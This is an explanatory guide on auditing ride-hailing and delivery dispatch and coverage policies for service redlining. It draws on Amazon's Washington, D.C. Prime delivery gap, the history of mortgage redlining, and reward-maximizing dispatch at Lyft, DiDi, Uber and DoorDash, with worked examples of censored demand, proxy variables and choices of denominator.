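# Auditing dispatch and delivery systems for neighborhood service gaps that arise without protected attributes

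## What service redlining is and what an audit looks for

Service redlining is persistently worse service in areas where a protected or historically excluded group lives, whether or not anyone intended it. It can arise wherever a company allocates limited capacity, such as when it chooses which streets its vans cover or which rider gets the only free car nearby. Ride-hailing companies and online retailers leave many of these decisions to software. Some neighborhoods may get worse service even if the software has no data on anyone's race or income. An audit tries to establish whether they do, how large the difference is and what causes it.

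Amazon's deliveries in Washington, D.C., are an example. In 2023, a membership in Amazon Prime, the retailer's fast-delivery program, cost $139 a year throughout the city. More than 74% of Prime packages across the District arrived within two days of checkout, but 25% did in ZIP code 20019, east of the Anacostia River, and 24% did in neighboring 20020. Two years earlier, the share in those two ZIP codes had been above 72%. These figures come from *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, a December 2024 lawsuit announcement from the D.C. Attorney General's Office. Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024) described the ZIP codes, which include Anacostia and Deanwood, as majority Black and low-income. Amazon denied that it had discriminated or deceived anyone. It ended the difference in treatment in April 2026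 and settled that October for $8.25 million, according to the Attorney General's statement, which the local blogger Prince Of Petworth reprinted in *DC AG* (2026).

### From mortgages to deliveries

The word "redlining" comes from American mortgage lending, where it means denying people credit because of where they live, even if they qualify. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* traces the federal part of the practice to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which began insuring mortgages in 1934. The FHA was instructed to insure "economically sound" loans, and its staff concluded that no loan could be sound in a neighborhood that was Black or might become so. The agency's 1938 manual recommended covenants that reserved housing for one race. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racially motivated redlining.

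Popular accounts of this history focus on the maps of another agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which colored its lowest-rated neighborhoods red. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) concluded that those maps had little effect on where either agency's loans went. The HOLC had made 90% of its loans before its map project began, according to the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), a brief on the same research. The agency also did not release the maps to private lenders, according to NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods*. The FHA avoided Black borrowers from its first day and kept its own maps, which have since been destroyed. In Baltimore, the researchers found 25 Black households with FHA-insured loans between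 1935 and 1940, compared with hundreds with HOLC loans.

So a less visible map did the damage, and an auditor today can likewise mistake the most visible delivery map for the cause of a service gap. The FHA's case also shows how an instruction that mentions only financial soundness can lead to exclusion by area when people apply it. FHA staff did write race into their manual, but a modern delivery or dispatch system can produce a similar pattern without anyone doing so.

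Because of that possibility, an audit needs separate terms for measurement and judgment. A service gap is a measured difference in service between areas, regardless of its cause or fairness. If riders near a stadium wait longer on match nights, that is a service gap. A gap becomes service redlining only if it persists and affects areas where a protected or historically excluded group lives. According to the Attorney General's figures, the Washington gap meets both conditions, whatever Amazon's reasons were.

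### Dispatch policies and coverage policies

An allocation policy is a learned or written rule that determines which places or requests get limited service capacity. The two types that matter here work on very different timescales.

A dispatch policy matches vehicles to individual requests. At Lyft, the US ride-hailing company, software collects all waiting requests and available drivers every few seconds and matches them. It can also delay a request to look for a better match, or reject it. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) uses an example to show why the company matches in batches. Driver A is three minutes from the first rider and Driver B is two minutes away. A second rider then requests a trip, five minutes from B and ten from A. Sending each rider the nearest free driver in turn makes the total wait 12 minutes, while the opposite pairing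 reduces it to eight. This pairing makes the first rider wait a minute longer, and similar trade-offs recur throughout this subject.

Lyft's policy takes as inputs the driver's location, the time, the vehicle type, trip fares, and nearby supply and demand. From these it learns by trial to make a number called the reward as large as possible. At Lyft, the reward is the driver's earnings in dollars, with zero for idle time. The value function is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a given place and time. For example, if two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am, and one earns $300 before logging off and the other $150, the value of being in Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225. Lyft's value map of San Francisco shows high values only around downtown at night, and over a much wider area on a weekday morning.

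A coverage policy determines where a service is offered, or at what speed. It usually applies to whole ZIP codes or districts and can last for years, as the Washington arrangement did from June 2022 to April 2026. It tends to use few inputs. When Amazon rolled out same-day delivery, it left out the predominantly Black Boston neighborhood of Roxbury, and the company said it typically excluded ZIP codes with too few Prime members to justify sending vans. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?* (2016) compared this with Google Fiber, a high-speed internet service that Google first offered only in neighborhoods with enough demand.

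An auditor can map the boundary that a coverage policy leaves. A dispatch policy may leave no boundary, in which case the gap appears only when the waiting times from millions of separate matches are added up and compared between districts.

### Treatment, effect and the role of location

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, for which the law restricts unequal treatment. None of the inputs just listed is a protected attribute, but an input can be a proxy for one, meaning that it carries information about the attribute without naming it. In a segregated city, ZIP code is a proxy for race, and so is anything that varies with ZIP code, which could include the number of Prime members or the average fare.

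Not every use of location is suspect. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts flood insurance, where a property's location is part of the physical risk, with a credit score that drops because the applicant lives in a poor neighborhood. Location in dispatch seems to fall between the two. A car that is ten minutes away can't arrive sooner, but the dispatch policy's own earlier decisions may be part of the reason so few cars are closer.

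Unequal service can result from disparate treatment, where someone intentionally serves an area worse because of who lives there, as the FHA did openly. It can also result from disparate impact, where a rule that doesn't refer to a group still leaves that group worse off. The Federal Reserve Board's definition of redlining in lending covers only disparate treatment. Service redlining covers both, because an auditor can often measure the effect long before learning anything about the motive. Auditors address which of the two the law forbids, and in which industries, when they choose a standard for the audit.

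Removing race from the inputs rules out neither intentional discrimination nor unequal service. A manager could deliberately avoid Black neighborhoods with a list of ZIP codes, or could adopt a membership threshold without that aim and end up with much the same list. For a learned policy, an auditor asking about intent has to look at the people who chose the reward and those who kept the policy running after they learned what it did.

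The Washington lawsuit establishes little about whether the exclusion was discriminatory in either sense, because the Attorney General's claims concerned deception. He alleged that Amazon kept charging customers full price without telling them about the change, but he accepted that a company may change its operations to protect employees. Amazon's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made a "deliberate choice" solely to protect drivers, after targeted acts against people delivering its packages, as Hadero (2024) reported in *Lawsuit*.

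### Three origins that look the same from the street

The screen doesn't show a household why its deliveries are slow, or a rider why they cannot get a car. The cause may be a learned policy that favors other places because serving them brings more reward. It may be a fixed business formula applied everywhere, such as a minimum number of members per ZIP code. Or it may be a list of specific places that someone chose to exclude.

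The evidence for assigning a case to one of these mechanisms varies in quality. In Washington, both sides agree that Amazon made a decision about two specific ZIP codes, so there is little doubt that this was an exclusion list. The evidence for a membership formula in the same-day case is the company's own explanation. Azagirre and colleagues explain in detail how Lyft's learned policy works, but showing that it could produce a gap is not evidence that it has. Most of the public cases involve human rules or causes that nobody has established, so it would be wrong to count them as findings about machine learning.

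An auditor must distinguish the origins of a service gap because they require different repairs and support different inferences. Retraining a model will not restore service to a ZIP code that a manager has excluded, and if the model's reward favors long trips from wealthy districts, it will still do so after the exclusion list is deleted. An exclusion list is evidence about the people who wrote it, but not about what a learned policy prioritizes.

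In real systems the origins also mix. At DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, the usual dispatch pipeline first applies rules that discard any pairing of driver and order that is too far apart or outside the service range. Learned models then predict whether the driver will accept and whether either party will cancel. A hand-tuned formula turns those predictions into a score, and a conventional matching method picks the assignments. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the filtering rules but replaced the later steps with a single trained model, which ran on live traffic in three cities. If a rider at the edge of a city gets no car, the rules may therefore have discarded the possible pairings before the model scored anything.

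A system that its makers describe as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) may be only partly learned. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a DiDi system that learns the long-run value of places but uses an ordinary optimizer to make matches. An audit finding that blames "the algorithm" is too coarse for such a system because it doesn't identify which part produced the service gap.

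Service gaps can also have causes outside the company's software. Drivers may turn down requests from certain areas, or few drivers may live nearby. If a learned model correctly predicts those refusals and sends fewer offers, both the drivers and the model contribute to the gap. Sometimes an auditor cannot separate the two and should report "cause unknown."

### The order of an audit

The steps below depend on one another, so their order matters.

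1. Define underservice. Choose the measure, decide which areas or customers are comparable, and describe how outcomes would vary across places if the system were fair. That description is the fair world.
2. Collect the data, and look for censored demand, which is demand that never enters the data because the service was missing or too slow to use.
3. Test whether the observed pattern departs from the fair world by more than chance would explain.
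4. Find which part of the system, if any, causes the gap.
5. Infer the implied weight, meaning the value that the policy's choices suggest it places on serving one area rather than another.

The definition has to be settled before anyone examines the data, because an auditor who has already seen the results can pick a definition to suit them. Jafta and colleagues' six-step protocol, which applies generally to decisions about people in places, requires the party with authority over the audit to fix these choices in advance. They also tested a badly chosen model of a fair world, one that made no allowance for legitimate geographic clustering. In simulated cities where the truth was known, an audit using that model flagged 15.9% of fair systems as unfair, when the intended rate was 5%. The protocol determines whether there is a disparity, but finding the cause takes other methods and usually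 other data.

How far down the list an auditor can get depends largely on access. An outside audit uses only what can be learned from customers, public records or test requests. That can be enough to check a coverage policy, since anyone can enter an address and see what the company offers there, but it is much weaker evidence of causes. According to the D.C. Attorney General's Office, when Prime members in the excluded ZIP codes complained about slow shipping, Amazon's representatives told them the delays were "never on purpose". The members had no way to check that from their own orders.

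In an inside audit, the auditor has access to the operator's logs, simulator, code or model, and can switch off one component at a time or take a result the company knows only as an average and break it down by neighborhood. In Lyft's 2021 experiments, the learned policy failed to find a driver for 13% fewer requests. Despite that overall improvement, the number could have risen in a few districts, and the logs could show which ones.

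Even an auditor with access to the logs can see only what the system did. At DiDi, a pairing that the system never offered to a driver has no recorded outcome, so nobody knows whether the driver would have accepted it. The logs also don't show residents who gave up opening the app, so the auditor may need surveys or test requests to find them.

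## How a policy that maximizes reward comes to underserve an area

A learned dispatch policy scores each trip by what it pays and where it leaves the driver. Over thousands of matches, cars tend to collect where drivers earn most, and other areas can end up with too few. Lyft has published enough about its system to trace how the scoring formula leads to these shortages. Shortages can also result from how a company forecasts demand, how many customers it requires before it sends a van, or drivers' own choices.

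### How Lyft scores a match

Each batch of waiting riders and free drivers at Lyft is a maximum-weight assignment problem. Every possible pairing of a rider i and a driver j has a weight wᵢⱼ, a number for how good the match would be. The software sets aᵢⱼ to 1 if it makes the match and to 0 if it doesn't, and looks for the choices that maximize

Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ

with no more than one rider per driver and one driver per rider. Standard techniques such as the Hungarian method solve this problem. Engineers can also filter out some pairings in advance. According to Azagirre and colleagues, most improvements to Lyft's matching over the years amounted to a better choice of weights or filters, so an inside audit should probably start with those.

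In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever takes actions and collects rewards. Lyft made each driver an agent, because treating the whole matching system as one agent would have meant choosing among an unmanageable number of combined assignments at every step. A driver's state, s, consists of the place, the time, and local supply and demand. The driver can serve a request or stay idle, and the reward is what the driver earns. All drivers share one value function, V(s), which covers the next few hours.

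The weight of a match is then

w = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

where r is the expected immediate earnings from the trip, p is the probability of a cancellation, s′ is the driver's state at the destination and d is the length of the trip. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later earnings count for less. V(s) is what the driver could expect to earn without this particular trip. The weight therefore estimates how much better off the match would leave the driver, including the benefit or cost of ending up somewhere else.

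This formula does not measure how long a rider has waited or what happens to a rider who gets no car. A long pickup lowers the weight only if it makes a cancellation more likely. But Azagirre and colleagues simplified the published version, leaving out features of the live system such as swapping a driver from one rider to another. Some of those features may protect riders who would get no car under the formula alone.

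After each match, the software corrects its estimate for the place where the driver started:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

The learning rate α sets how much a single trip can change the estimate V(s), which rises if the trip was worth more than expected. A driver who sits idle earns nothing, so the estimated value of that location falls slightly with each four-second cycle the driver waits.

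Lyft tested the policy in 2021 by switching it on and off in blocks of hours across its markets. Besides the drop in unfilled requests, rider cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated that the policy would add more than $30 million in revenue a year through millions of additional rides. "There weren't more people using Lyft," co-author Sébastien Martin told Kellogg Insight (2023), his business school's magazine. The gain came from making better use of the drivers. An auditor would want to know where those drivers had been before and who relied on them there.

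### DiDi's version

DiDi's system, which Qin, Tang and colleagues describe in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), has the same structure. Its reward is the price of the trip, of which the driver receives a fixed percentage. A driver's state is a hexagonal map cell and a time slot of a few minutes. DiDi learned the value of each state from past trips, typically a month's worth, and updated its policy every few days or weeks, whereas Lyft's values change in real time. DiDi's formula counts the drive to the rider as part of the trip, so a distant pickup lowers the score. DiDi deployed the first learned version in more than 20 large Chinese cities. In tests, a later version based on a neural network improved driver income and the share of orders served by 0.5% to 2%.

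Before DiDi's engineers used learning, their dispatch software minimized pickup distance. They also considered maximizing price to raise income, but rejected it. When orders outnumber drivers, software with that objective would serve the most expensive orders first, and Qin and colleagues warned that it would repeatedly ignore short trips. Adding the value of the destination makes the policy account for later income, but it can also cause the policy to repeatedly ignore a different group of riders.

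### Why the cheaper trip can win

Suppose one driver is free and two riders are waiting. One rider wants a $12 trip to area A, where V is $20, and the other wants a $14 trip to area B, where V is $12. Assume that neither rider will cancel and that both trips take the same time, with γᵈ equal to 0.95. V(s) drops out of the comparison because the driver is the same in both cases.

- Trip to A: 12 + 0.95 × 20 = 31.0
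- Trip to B: 14 + 0.95 × 12 = 25.4

The driver goes to A, although that trip pays $2 less. For the two trips to tie, the trip to B would have to pay 0.95 × (20 − 12) = $7.60 more than the trip to A, or $19.60 in all. Nobody at the company has to choose that $7.60 difference or even know about it, though an auditor can sometimes recover such a figure from the policy's observed choices.

The policy first hurts people traveling to B, many of whom are presumably going home. It affects people leaving B less directly. The formula contains no value for the pickup location, so it doesn't mark down requests from B. But riders in B depend on cars that have just dropped someone off nearby, and if fewer trips end there, the nearest free car will usually be farther away.

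If a second driver is free, both riders can get a car, so the $7.60 matters mainly when cars are scarce. But if the free driver is downtown, where V is $26, the trip to B has a weight of 14 + 11.4 − 26 = −0.6. A match with a negative weight lowers the total, so the best solution leaves the driver idle and the rider without a car. This follows from the published formula, but Azagirre and colleagues don't report whether it ever happens on the live system.

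Uber has confirmed that it steers drivers this way on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* (2025) describes a learned value function that Uber uses for matching in more than 400 cities. The function nudges matches "towards higher-value states and away from low-value states." A model trained only on completed trips would not account for the time drivers spend waiting, so Uber's engineers added idle periods with a reward of zero. The model therefore assigns a lower value to trips to what Uber calls "dead-end locations." In tests, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%.

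The steering happens in a deployed system, but we can't tell whether it produces service redlining, because Uber doesn't identify the dead ends. They could be poor neighborhoods, industrial estates, or the outer edge of a city.

A driver shortage can also partly correct itself, but only if people in the area keep requesting rides. V measures what a driver can earn in a place, so it should rise when drivers are scarce and demand continues. Azagirre and colleagues saw this in Miami, where driver values rose around New Year's Eve as demand increased and drivers were scarce. In the two-area example, suppose a driver in B picks up a $14 trip to A. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of B rises from $12 to 12 + 0.1 × (14 + 19 − 12) = $14.10, so the next trip to B needs a smaller premium.

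### Demand that disappears from the records

Many riders in an underserved area may have stopped requesting trips. The trips they would have taken are censored demand, meaning demand that is missing from the data, so a planner who relies on the remaining data can shrink the service without noticing.

In a hypothetical area B, people want 60 trips a day. The planner forecasts demand from the trips completed in the previous round and supplies enough cars for 90% of the forecast. The first forecast is correct.

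| Round | Forecast | Trips supplied | Share of true demand | Operator's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 54 | 49 | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 49 | 44 | 73% | 90% |
| 4 | 44 | 39 | 66% | 90% |
| 5 | 39 | 35 | 59% | 90% |

After five rounds, area B gets 60 × 0.9⁵, or about 35 trips. True service has fallen to 59%, but the operator still measures 90% because it divides completed trips by forecast trips. If the planner supplied 100% of the forecast in area A, service there would stay at 100%, and a difference of ten percentage points in the planning rule would produce a service gap of 41 points.

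Real operators have better data than this. A ride-hailing company can log requests it fails to fill, and Lyft's measure of unavailability counts them. If everyone who failed to get a car kept asking, a forecast based on requests would stay at 60 and service would stay at 90%. But if half of the unserved riders give up after each round, requests fall by 5% a round, and by the fifth round B gets 44 trips, or 73% of true demand. The operator's measure again stays at 90%, because it leaves out people who no longer open the app.

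The same gap in the data can bias a value function. If residents of B have given up on the service, drivers there will wait a long time, and the software will record that as evidence that B is a poor place for drivers. The correction that worked in Miami depends on unmet requests, and B has few of them.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System*, describe this loop for rebalancing, the practice of sending empty cars to places where the company expects requests. Cars go where recorded demand is high, service gets worse elsewhere, and people there use it less. Guo and colleagues mapped demand and poverty in New York City and found lower ride-hailing demand in places with more poor residents, such as upper Manhattan, the Bronx and lower Brooklyn. The maps are consistent with the loop, but they would look much the same if residents couldn't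 afford the fares. To break the loop, the researchers added demographic information to the forecasts and fairness weights to the rebalancing. In simulations based on real trips, this cut the standard deviation of waiting times by 6.48% and the average wait by 0.49%. The simulations support the remedy, but nobody in these accounts has observed the loop in a live system, which would require an independent measure of what people wanted.

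### Areas written off too early

A learned policy may have too few observations of an area to value it correctly, even if residents keep asking for rides. In its basic form, Lyft's value estimate for a state, V(s), changes only when a trip involves that state. DiDi's later system, described in Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022), starts every place's value at zero and learns from matches as they happen.

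An estimate that is too high tends to correct itself, because it attracts drivers, who then earn less than expected. An estimate that is too low keeps drivers away, which delays its correction. Suppose B is really worth $12, but a slow first evening has left the estimate at $6. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring random variation, each visit closes a tenth of the remaining error, so the error is still $4.86 after two visits and takes 40 visits to fall to 9 cents.

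In DiDi's system, such errors could matter more later in the day. The software scores a match partly on the fare and partly on the change in location value. When Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues tuned the weights in simulation for one large city, the weight on location value rose from 0.57 at the start of the day to 0.99 at the end. They attribute the rise to the values being unreliable early on and improving with more samples. That is reasonable for the city as a whole, but a cell with few trips may still have a poor estimate in the evening, when the score depends almost entirely on it.

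Companies have several ways to limit the problem. Lyft estimates each place from overlapping zones, so the estimate for a quiet block also uses data from busier blocks nearby. Uber trains its model to treat neighboring places as similar. Both methods help when neighboring places are alike, but they can also spread a mistaken estimate across a boundary.

Another remedy is to experiment deliberately. DoorDash, the US food-delivery company, uses a learned policy to choose how much weight its dispatch software gives to fast delivery. To train the policy, Wu, Hou and Xie let the software pick settings at random in 0.5% of regions at a time for about two days (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, 2026). In a second round of the same length, it made half of its choices at random. They also added a penalty that stops the model from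 assigning high values to choices with little support in the data, which makes the policy safer to deploy but also favors what the company already does.

Deployed systems therefore have the conditions for an area to stay undervalued. The map of values from DiDi's live tests shows very different values for adjacent cells. Some of those differences are surely real, since a river or a highway can separate the cells. An auditor would need the number of visits behind each estimate to find out whether sparse data explains the rest.

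### Fixed costs and customer density

Coverage policies can exclude an area without any learning. Much of a delivery route's cost is the same however many people order, so the company needs enough customers in one place to pay for the route.

Suppose a van and its driver cost $300 a day and each parcel contributes $3 toward that cost, so the route breaks even at 100 parcels a day. If each member orders one parcel every 20 days, an area needs 2,000 members to break even. Areas A and B both have 10,000 households. In A, 30% are members, so the van carries 150 parcels and the route makes $150 a day. In B, 15% are members, so the route would carry 75 parcels and lose $75 a day. A company that requires 2,000 members everywhere will serve A and give B no service at all, even though B has half as many members as A.

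The figures in this example are invented, but it resembles Amazon's explanation for the gaps in its early same-day delivery coverage. The gap would come from a rule set by people and applied evenly.

An auditor who obtains a threshold like this should check when the company counted its members. A membership is worth less where the fast service is missing, so a count taken after the exclusion partly reflects the exclusion. The auditor should also check whether the company assessed each area alone. If vans on their way to A already pass through B, the extra stops might cost $100 a day instead of $300, and B's 75 parcels would then make a profit of $125.

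Density also matters in dispatch. DoorDash saves courier time by batching, or giving one courier several orders at once, which is easiest when orders are close together. Before DoorDash introduced the learned policy, couriers carried 47.5% of orders in batches over the whole day and 58% at dinner. The policy now picks one of five settings for each store every 20 seconds, from low, which encourages batching, to high, which favors speed. In a two-week test, it raised the share of batched orders by about half a percentage point, with no significant change in average delivery time.

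Wu and colleagues used a reward that combines delivery time with extra courier time, averaged over all the deliveries in a region. This average can improve while service in one neighborhood gets worse. If 80 deliveries to neighborhood A each arrive a minute sooner and 20 deliveries to neighborhood B each arrive three minutes later, the region's average delivery time falls by 12 seconds. The reward allows such a trade, but DoorDash's results don't show that its policy has made one. Wu and colleagues recommend that companies using such systems monitor differences between regions.

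### Where drivers choose to go

The dispatch policy doesn't control all of the cars' movements. Uber raises fares when requests outnumber the drivers nearby, which is called surge pricing. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) gives the example of a concert, where higher fares motivate drivers to head toward the venue or stay online longer. If some of those drivers leave B, people in B will wait longer, even though nothing else about B has changed.

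Surge pricing can also bring drivers into B if requests there outnumber cars, but it won't do much for an area where people have stopped making requests. Uber's report describes how the company expects drivers to react but doesn't measure what happens to the areas they leave. Outside auditors have measured surge patterns in Washington.

Surge fares can also affect the learned values, since a higher fare is a higher reward. DiDi's later system uses a running average of fares for each map cell so that a temporary price increase or promotion doesn't distort what the policy learns about a place.

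Drivers can also turn trips down. In most US markets, they see the drop-off location before they accept, and Uber reports that drivers decline or ignore a significant share of offers. The software may then learn from the refusals. DiDi's later system multiplies each match's score by the predicted chance that the trip will be completed, and it drops matches when that chance is below a threshold. If drivers often refuse to go to B, trips to B will score lower, and some may not reach a driver at all. Live tests of the system included special handling for orders that had waited a very long time, which would partly protect these riders.

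Once cars are scarce in an area, longer pickups make the shortage worse. If a typical trip takes 20 minutes, a driver who needs five minutes to reach each rider can complete 2.4 trips an hour, while one who needs 15 minutes can complete only 1.7. So an area that loses its nearby drivers also gets fewer trips from each driver who still comes. Economists call the extreme form of this spiral a "wild goose chase," and both Lyft and Uber present their dispatch systems as a way to prevent it.

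### Why deleting race changes little

None of these mechanisms uses race. The inputs in the two-area example were fares, travel times and the values of two places. If the company had recorded each rider's race and then deleted it, the scores would still be 31.0 and 25.4. If 90% of B's residents are Black, the policy's treatment of trips home to B mostly affects Black riders, even if the policy doesn't infer anyone's race.

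Deleting race guarantees only that two riders who request the same trip from the same corner at the same moment will get the same score, whatever their race. It doesn't address differences between corners, because a dispatch policy can't work without location, which remains a proxy for race.

California law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police narrative that leaves out explicit mentions of race, people's names and descriptions of skin color. It doesn't require removing addresses or neighborhoods. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) measured how much information about race remained by testing how well a model could predict from the redacted narratives whether the arrested person was White.

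Walia and colleagues used 1,445 police reports from 36 states. A language model rated each narrative for many kinds of clues, such as names, places and clothing, and a statistical model used the ratings to predict whether the person arrested was non-White. The researchers then removed the clues that each set of redactions would hide. Their score is the chance that the model rates a non-White person as more likely to be non-White than a White person arrested in the same county. Random guessing scores 0.5.

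| Information available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.821 |
| After the redactions California requires | 0.702 |
| After also removing location and more physical details | 0.627 |
| County demographics, alleged offense and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

The required redactions left a good deal of information about race. Walia and colleagues eliminated 43.1% of what was left by removing location and further physical details, such as hairstyle and eye color. Because they removed these together, the share due to location alone is unknown. The model may also be better or worse than a prosecutor at spotting clues.

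The size of the effect won't carry over to dispatch, where the software works with coordinates instead of prose. Location is also harder to remove from dispatch, because a driver needs an address to find a rider, while a prosecutor can read a file without one. Changing the reward is therefore more realistic than hiding the location. In *HCRide* (2025), for instance, a policy trained with fairness in its reward produced more similar waiting times across regions, though only in a model.

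### What the companies' tests can show

The live tests show that learned dispatch can help some places more than others, at least at the scale of whole cities. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues compared their policy with DiDi's standard, more shortsighted method in several cities. Driver income rose by 1.98% and 1.26% in two of the larger cities and by 0.28% in a medium-sized one. In one of the smallest, it fell by 0.74%, and the share of requests that ended in a completed trip fell by 0.82%. They suspect that when riders and drivers are sparse, the shortsighted method already works well, so planning ahead adds little. However, when Lyft tested its sparser, smaller regions separately from its dense ones, the learned policy improved results in both sets.

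A city or a set of regions is still much larger than a neighborhood, so an average over it can hide areas where service got worse. Suppose that 90% of Lyft's unfilled requests had come from areas where the number then fell by 20%, and the other 10% from areas where it rose by 50%. With total requests unchanged, the overall rate of unfilled requests would have fallen by 13%, the improvement Lyft reported. A 13% improvement in every neighborhood would have produced the same average.

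## Deciding in advance what counts as underservice

Breaking a citywide average down by neighborhood gives an auditor many numbers to choose from, and different choices can lead to opposite verdicts. Before seeing any of the numbers, the auditor has to decide how to measure service, what to divide it by, and which differences between neighborhoods can justify a gap.

### What to measure

The simplest measure of underservice is whether the company offers the service at an address. This works for auditing a coverage policy but is too crude for most ride-hailing audits, because the app may work everywhere in a city while cars rarely come to some parts of it.

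The quoted wait is the estimate a rider sees before requesting a car. It exists even for riders who then give up, but it is the company's own prediction. If the software underestimates waits in one neighborhood, the quotes there will look fine even though riders wait longer. The actual wait avoids that problem, but it exists only for people who got a car.

The auditor needs to know who canceled a request and when, because a rider who gives up after 15 minutes and a driver who drops a trip after seeing the destination both leave a canceled request in the log. An audit of waiting times also needs to consider fares. A five-minute wait at double the usual fare is not the same service as one at the normal fare, and a company can shorten waits by raising fares until enough riders drop out.

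### What to divide by

Two hypothetical areas, North and South, have 10,000 residents each. Over the same period, people in North open the app 2,000 times, make 1,000 requests and take 900 trips, while people in South open it 1,000 times, make 400 requests and take 360 trips. The average wait for completed trips is six minutes in both areas.

| Measure | North | South | South as a share of North |
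|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per 100 residents | 9 | 3.6 | 40% |
| Trips per 100 app openings | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| Trips per 100 requests | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| Average wait for completed trips | 6 min | 6 min | 100% |

A campaigner can truthfully say that South's residents get 40% as many trips as North's. The operator can also truthfully reply that a person who opens the app in South is 80% as likely to get a ride as someone who opens it in North, or that nine in ten requests succeed in both places after the same wait.

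They are also consistent with each other. South's residents open the app half as often as North's, are 80% as likely to request a car after opening it, and are just as likely to get one after requesting it, so they get 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 times as many rides per resident. Much of the disagreement is therefore about why people in South open the app so rarely. They may own more cars, or they may have learned that opening it is a waste of time.

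If they have given up, the missing openings are censored demand, which can build up over repeated rounds of poor service. Suppose South would have had 2,000 openings if its service were as good as North's. Its 360 trips would then be 18% of openings, and its rate would be 40% of North's instead of 80%.

Censored demand distorts the average wait for completed trips most. If riders everywhere close the app when the quoted wait is over ten minutes, the records include only trips with quoted waits of ten minutes or less. South's average could then stay at six minutes even if its trips fell from 360 to 36. Trips per resident would fall to 4% of North's level. The per-resident rate shows this loss because riders who give up are still counted as residents. Its weakness is that it also counts residents who never wanted a ride.

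Ideally the auditor would divide each area's trips by its need, meaning the trips people would take if a decent service were available. Suppose North needs 2,000 trips. If South needs only 800, because it has a train station, both areas get 45% of what they need. If South needs 3,000, because few residents own cars, it gets 12%. Need is probably the fairest denominator, but it is also the easiest to dispute because someone has to estimate it from surveys or car ownership.

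The basis for measurement should depend on the claim being tested. App openings are a reasonable basis for asking whether dispatch software serves everyone who tries to use it equally well. The number of residents or the level of need is better for asking whether a neighborhood has a usable service, and for judging most coverage policies, because excluded households can't place orders. In Washington, the two-day delivery figures were shares of packages, so they would have left out urgent orders that Prime members had stopped placing with Amazon. The D.C. Attorney General's Office also counted about 48,000 Prime members in the two excluded ZIP codes, a figure that doesn't depend on how much each member ordered.

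The auditor also has to decide how large a gap matters. People often borrow the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, under which one group's selection rate is substantially different if it is less than 80% of another's. South's rate of trips per app opening is exactly 80% of North's, and one fewer trip would put it below the threshold. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) points out that the agency behind the guidelines calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and that machine-learning researchers have given it too much weight. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. In South, 64% of openings end without a trip, compared with 55% in North, so South's failure rate is only 16% higher.

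### From places to people

Auditors need to know who lives in each area to tell whether a gap might be service redlining. Companies often have no record of their customers' race, so auditors usually match each pickup point or address to a census area and use that area's demographics instead.

An auditor who has names can estimate each person's race. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a lending platform that did this with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a surname with an address. For example, in a country that is 20% Black and 80% White, a person might have a surname whose bearers are half Black and half White, and live in an area that is 60% Black and 40% White. The weight for Black is 0.5 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.5 and the weight for White is 0.5 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.25, so the probability that this person is Black is 1.5/1.75, or 86%. The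 method is awkward for a service audit because the address affects both the estimated race and the service, so a difference between two neighborhoods can look like a difference between individuals.

Area averages can't show how individuals fared. Suppose Black riders account for 700 of South's 1,000 app openings and White riders for the other 300. The 360 trips could mean that both groups got a ride 36% of the time, that Black riders succeeded 30% of the time and White riders 50%, or that Black riders succeeded 45% of the time and White riders 15%. From the totals, we know only that Black riders took between 60 and 360 of the trips. Inferring individual treatment from such totals is called the ecological fallacy.

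In practice the auditor wouldn't know the 700, because the people opening the app include commuters and visitors who may not resemble the residents. The data can still support a claim that a mostly Black area gets fewer rides per app opening, which is the kind of claim service redlining involves. Showing that Black riders wait longer than White riders on the same corner would require individual records or matched test requests.

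### Which differences to excuse

Suppose the operator explains that South is more spread out. In both areas, its software finds a car for 50% of app openings in dense blocks and 30% in sparse ones. North has 1,500 openings in dense blocks and 500 in sparse ones, which produce 750 + 150 = 900 trips, or 45% of openings. South has 300 and 700, which produce 150 + 210 = 360 trips, or 36%. An auditor who left out density would blame the dispatch policy for a gap caused by South's geography. This error is called omitted-variable bias, a misleading result caused by ignoring a relevant factor that differs between groups.

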